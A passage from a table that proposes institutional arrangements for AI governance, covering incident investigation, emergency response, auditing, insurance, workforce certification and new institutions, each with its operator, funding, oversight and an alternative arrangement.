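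| Investigate incidents | An independent board created by statute | Public budget, with computing paid for by a levy | Legislature | Nonprofits such as METR investigate by invitation |
| Respond to emergencies | An AI desk in the national cyber agency | Public budget | Legislature, with regular outside exercises | A dedicated AI team in countries where developers are based |
| Set standards and audit developers | Standards bodies write the criteria and assigned auditors apply them | Statutory fees on developers | A regulator that can block a release | Developers choose auditors under independence rules, as in Illinois |
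| Insure the risks | Private insurers, or a mutual for the largest developers | Developers and deployers, through premiums | Insurance regulators | Government reinsurance for extreme losses |
| Train and certify the workforce | Universities and professional bodies | Employers, plus public scholarships | A national accreditation body | Foundations pay for fellowships |
| Start new institutions | A pooled fund with an outside manager | Foundations and developers | A board without donor seats | A public wealth fund that owns AI companies' shares |
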